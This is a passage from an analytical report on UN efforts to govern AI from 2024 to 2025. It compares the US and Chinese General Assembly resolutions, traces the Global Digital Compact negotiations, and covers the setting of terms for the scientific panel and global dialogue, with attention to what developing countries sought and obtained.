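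Perhaps the most useful sentence for developing countries is in the preamble, where the Assembly emphasised that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. This is broader than a right to training courses because it includes the opportunity to produce AI. But a preamble gives reasons and contains no request for action, and the same sentence also requires respect for intellectual property rights, which mostly belong to companies in richer countries.

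The July resolution also strengthened the language on a "non-discriminatory" business environment. In March the Assembly had recognised a need for collaboration to promote one, and in July it called on the international community to provide one. Ten days before the July resolution was adopted, the US Treasury had proposed to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu immediately used the resolution's phrase to criticise Washington, saying that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

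China and the G77 both objected to discrimination, but they may have objected to different forms of it. China wanted to remove obstacles to its own industry. A government such as Senegal's mainly wants to be able to buy chips, whoever makes them, and might gain little if American investors returned to Shanghai. The clause is general enough to cover both aims, which is probably why it attracted so many sponsors.

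China got less on the UN's role. Fu said his government wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, as "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". The Assembly instead supported a central UN role in "international development cooperation". Under that wording, the UN could coordinate training and finance without any special claim to write the rules for AI.

The text also has much less on safety. It repeats most of the March definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including respect for human rights, but drops the requirement that systems preserve privacy. It has no counterpart to the March paragraphs on testing, incident reporting or ending the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The phrase "internationally interoperable", which describes national rules and standards that can work together, occurs five times in the March resolution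 and never in the July one. Interoperability is one way for a club's standards to spread, because a country that wants its rules to fit with everyone else's will usually start from the ones already in use.

Even so, Washington treated the second resolution as an extension of the first. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said it had been negotiated to "further the vision and approach" of the March resolution, according to a news report reposted on kbin.life. The open-source clauses show how the two sides could compromise. The Assembly noted both the benefits of open models, which the leaders in Havana had favoured, and "the potential risks". The South Centre (2024) read the resolution broadly, as an effort both to build AI capacity and to make the technology ethical, equitable and beneficial to all.

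### The two texts on the five questions

The two resolutions differ mainly in emphasis, as a comparison of their clauses shows.

| Question | Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak? | All states, with support for "effective, equitable and meaningful" participation by developing countries; companies, researchers and civil society may help to shape governance | All states, with the same words on developing countries; companies and others appear chiefly as sources of help |
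| Who decides? | Each government, through its own laws; the UN system helps to build consensus | Each government, through its own plans; the UN coordinates development cooperation |
| Who is bound? | Nobody; the firmest request on use is to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Nobody; the firmest requests are for cooperation and a non-discriminatory business environment |
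| Who may inspect? | No international body; states promote testing, and users and outsiders can report flaws | No provision |
| Who benefits? | Everyone in principle; developing countries through finance, skills and technology on agreed terms | Much the same, with more detail on training and an emphasis on equal opportunities |

Neither resolution creates tiers, gives a state a larger say because it hosts a frontier company, or requires any state to accept an inspector. Every UN member could object to either text, and the recommendations leave each government to regulate AI as it chooses. Both texts distinguish between developed and developing countries, but only to identify who should give help and who should receive it.

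In almost identical terms, both resolutions supported developing countries' "participation and representation" in international forums on AI governance. That wording could mean a full vote in a deciding tier or only a consultative seat, so supporters and opponents of a small deciding board could both quote it in good faith. The vagueness helped everyone to agree, but it postponed the argument about who decides.

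### Who backed both, and who explained why

Many governments sponsored both powers' texts. The July resolution had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News, and the March one had 123. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 70 must have sponsored both.

The opening lists of sponsors show more about which countries were closest to each proposal. The July list, in the draft that the UN General Assembly circulated on 25 June, has 28 countries, half of them African. Thirteen of the 28 had also sponsored the March text: China, Algeria, Egypt, Equatorial Guinea, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Liberia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Qatar, Sierra Leone, Tanzania and Zambia. Four of these, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, were on the opening list both times.

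The other fifteen had not sponsored the American text. They include Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all of which were under US sanctions and had an evident interest in a clause against discrimination. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa had sponsored the American text in March but were not among the first sponsors of the July resolution, though the final number of sponsors is large enough that they could have joined later.

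These lists support few further conclusions. A government that sponsors a non-binding promise of assistance gives up almost nothing and may please a large partner. Those that backed both texts may have been following a considered policy of staying out of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but they could just as easily have been taking whatever help was on offer. Neither resolution forced a government to choose between rival sets of rules, or between access to technology and a vote on its control. A proposal that offered a poor country chips in return for accepting rules it could not amend would be a harder test.

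Explanations of position, the statements diplomats make around an adoption, might have revealed more, but no developing country gave one at the March meeting. Thomas-Greenfield gave the US interpretation of technology transfer, the Secretariat read out the names of the new sponsors, and the Assembly immediately adopted the text.

Only Mexico tried to comment on the AI resolution. Its delegate, Ms. Curzio Vila, asked for indulgence to give her country's view after the Assembly had adopted Turkmenistan's resolution. Mexico is not in the G77 or on the list of sponsors, though Cai and Guan count it among the Southern states able to push their own rules.

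The president, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, stopped Mexico's representative because the Assembly had closed the AI item. She replied that Mexico had asked for the floor in time. He said he had been advised that the request came too late. The record includes her protest but not Mexico's view of the text.

The UN's press summary of the July meeting, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, covers only one speech about the AI resolution, China's introduction of it. China's representative said that developing countries had not been able to gain full access to AI or its benefits. The United States and China explained their resolutions, but neither the summary nor the March record contains a developing country's account of why it accepted them.

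### What a tiered design would have to offer

Neither resolution was a response to a tiered proposal, so they are only indirect evidence of how their supporters might receive one. A government that sponsored the July text could object that the trade bans in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would create the opposite of a non-discriminatory business environment and deny uncertified countries equal opportunities to develop AI.

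Defenders of the scheme could fairly reply that a rule applying the same test to every country need not be discriminatory, any more than an aviation safety standard is. The dispute would then be about who wrote the test and who marked it. If a few leading states did both, a government that failed would have good reason to suspect that the standard protected those states' industries as well as their citizens. The demands for participation and access support each other here, because a country with a vote on the test could help keep it fair.

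The two resolutions would do little for the Dakar university whose chip order the invented board blocked. Senegal, a sponsor of the March text, could cite both in its complaint. The exporting state could answer that technology is transferred only on mutually agreed terms, and that it had not agreed. Senegal would have the stronger argument about equal opportunities but would still not get the chips. A developing country that learned from this would seek specific commitments in any tiered design, such as a guaranteed quantity of computing time or a right to appeal a refusal. The Compact talks, already under way, gave governments an early chance to seek firmer promises, and China would later build its own organisation around capacity-building.

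A less obvious lesson is that governments want to keep control over national policy. Both resolutions repeatedly defer to national priorities, and in March the Assembly accepted that governments have "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". A tiered system that let national regulators apply broad standards would fit that principle fairly well. A single licensing threshold for all countries would be harder to justify, though countries with no large training runs might not mind a threshold that only foreign companies could reach.

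The resolutions offer almost no guidance on whether developing countries would accept international inspectors at data centres, because neither sponsor raised the question.

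## The Global Digital Compact negotiations, 2024

In the months when the General Assembly adopted its two AI resolutions, governments were also negotiating permanent UN bodies for AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that also covers internet access, data and online safety. World leaders adopted the compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider UN declaration. Two ambassadors, Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden, led the talks as co-facilitators. They wrote each draft and revised it after hearing governments' comments. The AI provisions went through six versions between April and September. By the end, governments had opened the planned bodies to every country but had also cut back the bodies' tasks and removed a $100 million fund.

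### What developing countries asked for first

Uganda chaired the G77 in 2024, and on 12 February its deputy ambassador, Godfrey Kwoba, set out the group's priorities (Group of 77, 2024). He wanted the UN to lead, and he called for "full and equal participation of all countries in any decisions and processes" concerning recommendations on AI governance. In May 2023 the group had asked only for "effective participation" in exploring norms. Kwoba went further by mentioning decisions, although he was still referring to recommendations rather than binding rules.

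Kwoba repeated the group's 2023 proposal for an international technology framework with preferential access for developing countries, and asked for technology transfer "on favorable terms". He wanted an end to "technological monopoly" and to unilateral coercive measures, the UN's usual term for sanctions that states impose without Security Council approval. American controls on chip exports might fit that description, but Kwoba did not mention them. Iran's delegate, who raised such measures in April, was plainly thinking of the sanctions on Iran.

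Much of the statement was about procedure. Kwoba insisted that governments should drive the process throughout, and complained that the co-facilitators' issues paper had left out technology transfer even though the group had raised it repeatedly. He also asked for more time between readings, because small delegations have to consult experts in many institutions at home before they can comment on a draft.

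By the next meeting, on 29 February, the co-facilitators had circulated an outline in which the AI chapter was only a placeholder, pending other UN talks. Several governments nevertheless described what they wanted. The Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN supported the G77 statement and added some demands of its own:

- a principle of digital sovereignty, so that countries could regulate in line with their own values and priorities;
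- fair payment to individuals for the personal data that helps to create digital wealth;
- attention to safety, security and explainability in developing AI;
- an annual UN forum to review progress.

According to the machine-generated summaries in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), Colombia complained that developing countries supply vast amounts of data but lack the infrastructure to profit from it. Costa Rica wanted negotiators to distinguish safe AI from unsafe AI and worried that no multilateral framework guided what companies and universities developed. China offered its own Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023, as a model for international rules.

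A distinct African position is harder to find. Nobody spoke for the African Group when governments first responded to the full draft on 5 April. African diplomats were involved in other roles, with a Zambian writing the text and a Ugandan speaking for the G77. The Democratic Republic of the Congo spoke for the French-speaking countries, asking for AI systems that reflect more languages and for a voluntary fund to reduce digital illiteracy. But the G77 includes many countries outside Africa, and the francophone group includes France and Canada, so neither statement shows what African governments as a group wanted from the AI bodies.

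### The zero draft

On 1 April the co-facilitators circulated a zero draft, the text from which a UN negotiation starts. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024) contained three proposals for new AI institutions:

- An International Scientific Panel on AI would assess risks and opportunities, publish reports every six months, give early warning where necessary, and support common definitions and methods of assessment.
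- An annual global dialogue would bring together experts from companies, universities, civil society and "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices".
- A Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies would open in 2025, with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions.

This version of the dialogue would have suited the leading AI states best. Few developing countries had a safety institute to send. The participants' tasks included promoting safety standards that had come out of the AI safety summits, and Britain had invited only a handful of developing countries to the first summit. Senegal could have sent an official, but much of the meeting would have been about standards that other governments had written. The draft might have had an effect similar to that of formal tiers, though it did not set any up.

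The fund would have paid for training, data sets and the computing power to run existing models on local data, which is close to what the hypothetical university in Dakar needed for its work in Wolof. It was also very small. At the rate Stanford University estimated for 2025, American private investors put $100 million into AI about every three hours.

### Who objected, and to what

Governments gave their first reactions on 5 April. In Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-made transcript, Uganda's delegate called the AI proposals "a good basis" on behalf of the G77. The group asked again for a leading UN role and for attention to AI's effects on jobs. But the co-facilitators had described technology transfer as "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", and the delegate said these qualifications went beyond the UN's 2030 development agenda and were "unacceptable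 to the group".

Most of the resistance to new institutions came from richer countries:

- Canada was "deeply concerned" about the scope and scale of the new bodies and funds.
- Britain wanted more detail and discussion before anyone set up permanent structures such as the panel and the dialogue, and doubted that the UN was the best place to write common definitions and standards.
- The European Union suggested that other forums might be better equipped for some of the work, and named the Global Partnership on AI among the bodies to build on.
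- The United States asked for "rigorous analysis" before any recommendation on UN governance of AI, and preferred to support existing UN bodies.
- Japan cited the UN's shortage of cash, and said it would continue to discuss AI in other forums.

Most of these governments already belonged to the clubs where AI rules were taking shape, so they needed a UN forum less than Senegal or Bangladesh did. But developing countries also raised concerns about duplication, so the objection was not simply a way to protect the clubs. The G77 said that governments should consider new mechanisms only if these filled gaps or strengthened existing arrangements, and it mentioned the cost. Vietnam and Mexico had similar questions. Switzerland correctly observed that a more complicated system would be harder for small countries with few diplomats to follow.

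Developing countries had different priorities for the AI section. China wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for global AI governance. Singapore, speaking for 55 small states, preferred to keep the wording open until the UN's expert advisory body on AI published its final report. Mexico wanted an agreement that would keep countries from being left behind in governance if they were not at the forefront of the technology. India took note of the panel and the fund but devoted more of its speech to data sovereignty and its own digital public services.

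Costa Rica, a G77 member, welcomed the panel, the dialogue and the fund, but its delegate asked "where are the decisions made" that the panel and the dialogue would inform. She saw "a vacuum" where governments ought to be able to develop and carry out solutions, and said that her country also favoured a specific body for research and development in technologies such as AI. No other developing country distinguished so clearly between advising and deciding that day.

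### Three revisions

The co-facilitators published their first revision on 15 May, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Rev.1* expanded the panel's subject matter to include other emerging technologies, but removed its six-monthly timetable and its early-warning role. In April, a South Centre (2024) commentary had praised the panel as an early-warning system. The revision also left the fund's $100 million unchanged and turned the dialogue into an International Contact Group, a yearly meeting of government experts on AI safety and governance, with companies and civil society in a supporting role.

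That revision also met two of the G77's requests. Governments would recognise the need for "full and equal participation of all countries" in governing new technologies, and would address AI's possible effects on employment. The group had less success with technology transfer, since the co-facilitators used the phrase "on mutually agreed terms" more consistently than before.

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev. 2* (2024), dated 26 June, replaced the contact group with an "Annual Global Dialogue" of member states. The panel would again cover only AI, report once a year and have "balanced geographic representation". These changes made the bodies fairer to developing countries, because a small ministry no longer needed an AI safety specialist to be eligible and the panel could not consist mostly of Americans and Europeans.

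But the co-facilitators also removed the panel's work on definitions, assessment methods and ways of reducing risk, along with the fund's $100 million figure. The first deletion matches what Britain had said in April, though other governments may have pressed for it as well. It mattered because definitions determine which models a rule covers and assessment methods determine which of them pass, and a panel with members from every region could have given developing countries some influence over both. With the panel no longer assigned this work, it was likely to stay in technical standards bodies, where, as Cai and Guan point out, those countries have the least influence.

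The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), followed on 11 July. It dropped the timetable for the panel's reports and no longer described the dialogue as "annual". It restored companies and civil society as participants alongside governments. It replaced a commitment to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management" with one to share best practices and promote common understanding. It also replaced the request that the Secretary-General establish a fund with an invitation to develop "innovative financing options". Javier Surasky, an analyst who compared the two versions line by line, found in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) that each change to the panel and dialogue removed precision or scope and made the commitments harder to put into practice.

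The wording on the UN's own role became more modest with each revision. The co-facilitators described the role as "central" in April, and it became "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July. But by July the UN would also help in "shaping" AI governance, not only in supporting it, so the revisions did not weaken its role in every respect.

One July change did give governments more control. In the zero draft, co-facilitators would have drafted the panel's terms of reference in consultation with "relevant stakeholders", a phrase that includes companies. Under the third revision, governments would settle the terms of both bodies through an intergovernmental process, led by one co-facilitator from a developed country and one from a developing country. This was close to the process led by member states that Kwoba had asked for in February, and it would give the G77 another chance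 to recover what it had lost.

### Broken silence

The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. According to Surasky, the G77, the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and others had objected by 16 July. Governments reopened several paragraphs, including those on AI, internet governance and the arrangements for monitoring the Compact. Surasky does not say which of them objected to the AI paragraphs, but he reports clashes between the United States and China, between both of them and the EU, and within the G77. The G77's objection therefore does not prove that it had a united position on the panel or the dialogue.

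From July, governments negotiated behind closed doors. The co-facilitators did not officially publish the third revision, as civil society organisations pointed out in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). Outsiders could not comment again until an online consultation on 22 August, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). Every UN member could still take part, but small missions may have lacked help from outside experts who could not see the text. In its comments that month, the South Centre asked negotiators to keep inclusive AI governance and capacity-building in the Compact.

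A fourth revision went out in late August, again under the silence procedure. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) names Russia and three G77 members (India, Eritrea and Iran) among those that objected this time. Their main complaints were about human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. For these governments at least, the last obstacle was control over their own networks, not the design of the AI bodies. The co-facilitators finished a new text on 6 September. A mailing-list message by the internet-policy specialist Fiona Alexander reported that by 10 September they had passed it to the President of the General Assembly and were urging all governments to accept it.

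The AI provisions barely changed between July and adoption. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces most of the adopted wording. The panel's name now includes "Independent", and a clause under which the panel's work "could" inform the dialogue has been removed. Little of the fund proposal was restored. Governments now "request" financing options from the Secretary-General instead of inviting them, and he must take account of the advisory body's recommendation for a global fund on AI. But the options must be voluntary, and the text does not restore an amount for the fund.

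### Which demands survived

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments to lead the process | G77 | Reached the text, for the talks on the panel and dialogue |
| Attention to AI's effects on jobs | G77 | Reached the text |
| Capacity-building | G77, China and others | Reached the text, without a sum of money |
| Equal participation in decisions | G77 | Weakened to "full and equal representation" |
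| A leading UN role in AI | G77, China | Weakened to an "important" role |
| Technology transfer on favourable terms | G77 | Weakened to "mutually agreed terms" |
| An annual forum to review the Compact | Bangladesh | Weakened to one high-level review in 2027–28 |
| Preferential access to advanced technology | G77 | Dropped; governments encourage partnerships on open models and computing power |
| An end to unilateral coercive measures | G77, China, Iran | Left out of the AI provisions in every draft |
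| A research and development body | Costa Rica | Dropped |

The group gained more on procedure than on access to technology. Richer governments could accept an intergovernmental process or a regionally balanced panel without giving up much, but preferential access would have required companies to sell or share technology on terms they had not chosen. In negotiations over a tiered regime, the leading states will probably bargain the same way, conceding seats on governing bodies more readily than access to chips.

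Changing "participation" to "representation" alters the meaning, because a country that participates in a decision can affect the result, but a country can be represented at a meeting where nothing is decided. The G77 had asked for participation in "decisions and processes". No wording could have given it equal participation in decisions, however, because the Compact created no body that makes them.

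### The count of 118 countries

On 19 September 2024, three days before the Compact's adoption, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*. Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed the body's expert members the previous October, and its interim ideas had influenced the zero draft. The final report found that 118 UN members, most of them in the Global South, were parties to none of seven prominent AI initiatives, while only seven countries were parties to all of them. The count of 118 is the best-known figure on exclusion from AI governance.

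The advisory body's sample consisted of:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the ministerial declaration from the AI summit in Seoul (2024).

The experts chose only initiatives from outside the UN that crossed regional lines, which excluded regional work such as the African Union's AI strategy and ASEAN's guide. They did not count a country as a party merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had the support of nearly every government, and the Assembly had adopted both of its 2024 resolutions without a vote. If the sample had included any of these UN agreements, the number of countries in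 none of the initiatives would have been close to zero.

The figure is therefore good evidence that most developing countries were missing from the clubs, but not that they had no part in international discussions of AI. The other headline number partly reflects the method, because only the G7's seven members could have joined a G7 statement. Readers also can't tell from the count whether a missing country had asked to join, been refused or never shown an interest. The World Internet Conference later repeated the 118 in its report on AI safety and governance. Without the rules for the sample, readers can easily mistake it for a count of countries with no voice anywhere. The figure also dates from 2024 and doesn't take later summit declarations into account.

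The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund, much as the co-facilitators had in April. It did not recommend an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but said that governments might need one if the risks became more serious and concentrated. It thus put off the question of who would run such an agency, which had been the focus of the tiered designs of 2023.

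### The Russian amendment

When the Assembly met to adopt the Pact on 22 September, Russia proposed adding a paragraph stating that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), a report by Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, lists Belarus and North Korea among the co-sponsors and describes the move as an attempt to derail the Pact.

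The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, then proposed that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the amendment fell without a vote on its contents. The Assembly then adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024) without a vote, with the Compact attached.

Russia's paragraph expressed a principle that many developing countries support, and the G77 had stressed national sovereignty in the Compact talks. But African governments evidently thought the negotiated package mattered more than another sentence about non-interference, and that reopening the text could endanger it. Their motion does not show how much they valued the AI bodies, because the Pact also dealt with debt, development finance and seats on the Security Council, which were probably more important to many of the 54 states.

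### What the Compact gave developing countries

Developing countries obtained a forum open to every government and a promise of shared scientific evidence from a regionally balanced panel. Both were useful. For example, a regulator in Dakar who cannot test a frontier model could at least cite an assessment written by neither the developer nor its home government. However, the adopted provisions do not give the panel a right to examine a company's models or data, so it has to rely largely on what others publish or choose to share.

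The Compact imposed no duties on frontier developers. Its provisions on AI oversight commit governments to "promote transparency, accountability and robust human oversight", but they set no thresholds and do not provide for licensing or inspections. The whole Compact applies only to the non-military domain, a restriction that the co-facilitators moved into its opening paragraphs in July.

In the terms of the tiered proposals, governments had created a consultative tier that included all of them, even the United States and China, with no deciding tier above it. Developing countries could therefore take part as formal equals, without accepting a lower rank. But Costa Rica's question about where decisions are made had no better answer in September than in April, because decisions about frontier models stayed with the companies and the governments that host them.

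In the global governance chapter of the same Pact, as drafted for adoption by the UN General Assembly, governments welcomed a new seat for sub-Saharan Africa on the board of the International Monetary Fund and urged further work on the Fund's quotas, which determine how many votes each member has. Because the Fund has real power and unequal votes, developing countries could bargain for a larger share. They could not do this on AI, where no such body existed.

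The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (May 2025) describes the Compact as the first truly multilateral instrument to deal comprehensively with digital governance and credits it with increasing representation. It also notes "considerable confusion" about how the Compact fits with existing UN processes, and leaves open how the Compact will affect digital divides.

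The G77's own response on the day was similar in tone but had little to do with AI. Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, hoped the Pact would not become "another futile exercise", according to South Centre's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China on the Pact* (2024). She regretted that it "falls short" on support for developing countries, but her complaint was about money and technology for dealing with climate change. On AI, she welcomed only the agreement to hold a global dialogue, and did not mention the scientific panel, the missing fund or the lack of power over developers.

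Nabbanja called the forum an "Annual Global Dialogue" under the UN's auspices. The June draft used that wording, but the text that the UN General Assembly had adopted does not include "annual". Her speechwriters may have worked from an old version, or the group may have been describing the forum it still expected to get. Governments had left the timetable and the other rules for the two bodies to further talks, and the Assembly did not adopt those rules until August 2025.

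## Setting the terms of the UN panel and dialogue, 2025 to February 2026

Governments took eight months to agree on how the Compact's scientific panel and global dialogue would work. Two UN ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, led the talks. Iraq chaired the G77 in 2025 and delivered its statements, but Kenya negotiated for the group. *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025) identifies Tony Oweke as Kenya's lead negotiator. Oweke later defended the dialogue for the Council on Foreign Relations.

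On 17 January the Group of 77 asked in general terms for an inclusive dialogue with a "strong intergovernmental foundation". By March it had a detailed plan that would have given governments considerable control over the panel.

### The group's own tiers

The Group of 77 modelled its plan on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments elect the leadership and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Under the plan, which the group presented on 14 March, government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would do the research in working groups.

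The group called this a "multi-tier governance structure". Unlike the tiers in the 2023 proposals, its tiers would have separated governments from scientists, with every government in the upper tier. The group wanted to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) addressed much the same problem, using lessons from nuclear, aviation and climate bodies.

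A plenary of governments would have given Senegal more say over the panel, but the United States and China would have gained more say too. If the plenary had approved reports, as governments do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, either power could have withheld approval to get a softer account of its own companies.

The group also wanted the panel to commission studies where research was missing, especially on developing countries, and to offer fellowships or training. It proposed two tracks for the dialogue: one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and another for companies, academics and civil society to discuss technical and ethical matters. The results would include policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks.

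Much of the March statement was a reply to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which had set out the co-facilitators' ideas a fortnight earlier. The group "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the experts and merging the dialogue with existing meetings. It saw no need to review either body in 2027–28. It also opposed moving the dialogue to a different place each year, saying this could make it harder for developing countries to take part.

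### From a plenary to "common understandings"

The co-facilitators issued five drafts before the final text. The text changed most on who would choose the experts and what the dialogue would produce. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describe the first two drafts. The later drafts are successive versions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

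| Text | Who would choose the experts | What the dialogue would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them elected by states | A summary; in New York years, also a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40, considering states' nominations; Assembly appoints | Summaries that feed a chapter on AI in the Compact review |
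| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts per nationality | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Secretary-General recommends, with no mention of states' nominations; at most two per affiliation | A negotiated declaration |
| Resolution, 26 August | Secretary-General recommends, considering states' nominations; at most two per nationality or affiliation | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

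In the zero draft, the experts elected by the Assembly would have contributed to reports that the Secretary-General's appointees controlled. No other version came as close to creating a consultative tier inside the panel.

The May draft was closest to the G77's plan. It included a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, hear from the panel and give it input. The plenary would also elect half of the committee that appointed the experts. In June the co-facilitators removed both the plenary and the committee. They also shortened the dialogue's mandate on capacity-building to "capacity gaps".

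Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that campaigns for human rights online, called the June draft "a clear regression". It regretted the loss of an independent appointment committee, whereas the G77 had rejected any selection committee and wanted governments to elect the bureau.

The United Nations draft of 24 June restored some of what the group had lost. The dialogue would now discuss building capacity in high-performance computing, and governments would work on an Assembly resolution about AI governance before the Compact review. The proposed resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). By 17 July the text had replaced it with a declaration that companies and civil society could also endorse.

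Between July and August, governments regained a role in nominations and a limit on experts from any one country, but lost the negotiated declaration. This looks like a trade, though the drafts do not show which government asked for what. Kenya's ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, told Mwaniki's outlet that fellow ambassadors often had to step in to break stalemates.

### How the two bodies work

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets out the following procedure:

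1. The Secretary-General publishes selection criteria and an open call. Governments can nominate candidates, and every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.
2. He recommends 40 people, weighing expertise, discipline, region and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee.
3. The General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, so a Senegalese member does not represent Senegal.
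4. The members choose their own leaders: as many as three vice-chairs and a pair of co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.
5. The panel publishes one summary report a year, with thematic briefs if it wishes. Its co-chairs take part in up to two discussions a year with the whole Assembly.
6. The panel presents the report at the dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from each group of countries. They choose the main topics and write a summary.
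7. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, also hold consultations among governments to agree on common understandings about priorities for AI governance. These feed into the Compact review.
8. During that review, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, governments may decide whether the arrangement continues.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for instance, that models above a certain size are more likely to help an amateur make a pathogen, but it could not recommend that governments license them. It must work from existing research, so it cannot fill the gaps the G77 wanted it to study, and it cannot cover military AI.

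In February the co-facilitators had also wanted the panel to give early warnings about new technologies. The resolution does not include this task, although the United Nations' *FAQ* still calls the panel an "early-warning system". The FAQ is more reassuring about the panel's independence, stating that UN officials do not review or approve its findings.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue has its own budget. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources", and developing countries that need help with travel depend on voluntary contributions from governments, companies, foundations and other donors. A frontier AI developer could therefore pay for officials from a poorer country to attend a discussion about regulating such companies. Contributions must be made public, which meets the G77's request for transparent funding. Because they are voluntary, however, small delegations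 can't be sure each year that anyone will pay.

### What the group conceded

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77, said that the group's flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". He said these included capacity-building, meaningful participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework.

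The group won language on capacity-building, which he put first, but no new funding. The Assembly "encourages" UN agencies to take the work of the panel and the dialogue into account when they help developing countries, within their existing resources, but does not provide fellowships.

The group did better on nominations. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' candidates, and the Assembly makes the appointments. But governments gave up the plenary and the elected bureau, which would have let them supervise the panel after choosing it.

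The dialogue produces a co-chairs' summary, but this commits nobody because governments do not negotiate it. The common understandings could carry more weight, but governments will try to agree on them only once, and the resolution does not specify their form.

The June wording that the two bodies "shall be reviewed" was softened to say that the Assembly "may" consider their future. The group had wanted no review at all. It also accepted that the dialogue would move between two cities and take place alongside other UN events, though still as a separate meeting.

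These were large concessions for a group with enough members to win a vote. A majority could have insisted on a plenary, but richer countries that opposed the arrangement might have contributed little money and few experts. The European Union's representative said it had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

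Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said the aim was to make the Global South "a key architect" of AI governance. The group shaped the details of the panel and dialogue, but the final text omitted most of the structure the group had designed in March.

### The launch and the American objection

The United States let the AI resolution pass, and the UN's press summary includes no American objection to it. The United States did oppose another text that morning. It demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and was the only country to oppose it.

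The United States stated its position much more plainly a month later. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

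The United States invoked national sovereignty to try to keep the UN away from American technology. The G77 also invoked it, but because developing countries wanted governments, including their own, to direct international work on AI.

The UN launched the dialogue on 25 September. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), by the American think tank CSIS, reports that the United States stayed away, while Microsoft and Meta took part. China warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Secretary-General Guterres said every country would have "a seat at the table of AI" for the first time.

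The Group of 77 welcomed the launch but wanted "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes". It also welcomed the Secretary-General's report on ways to finance capacity-building, which governments had requested in the Compact after dropping the $100 million fund. The group again listed affordable finance and technology transfer among its needs.

### Choosing the forty

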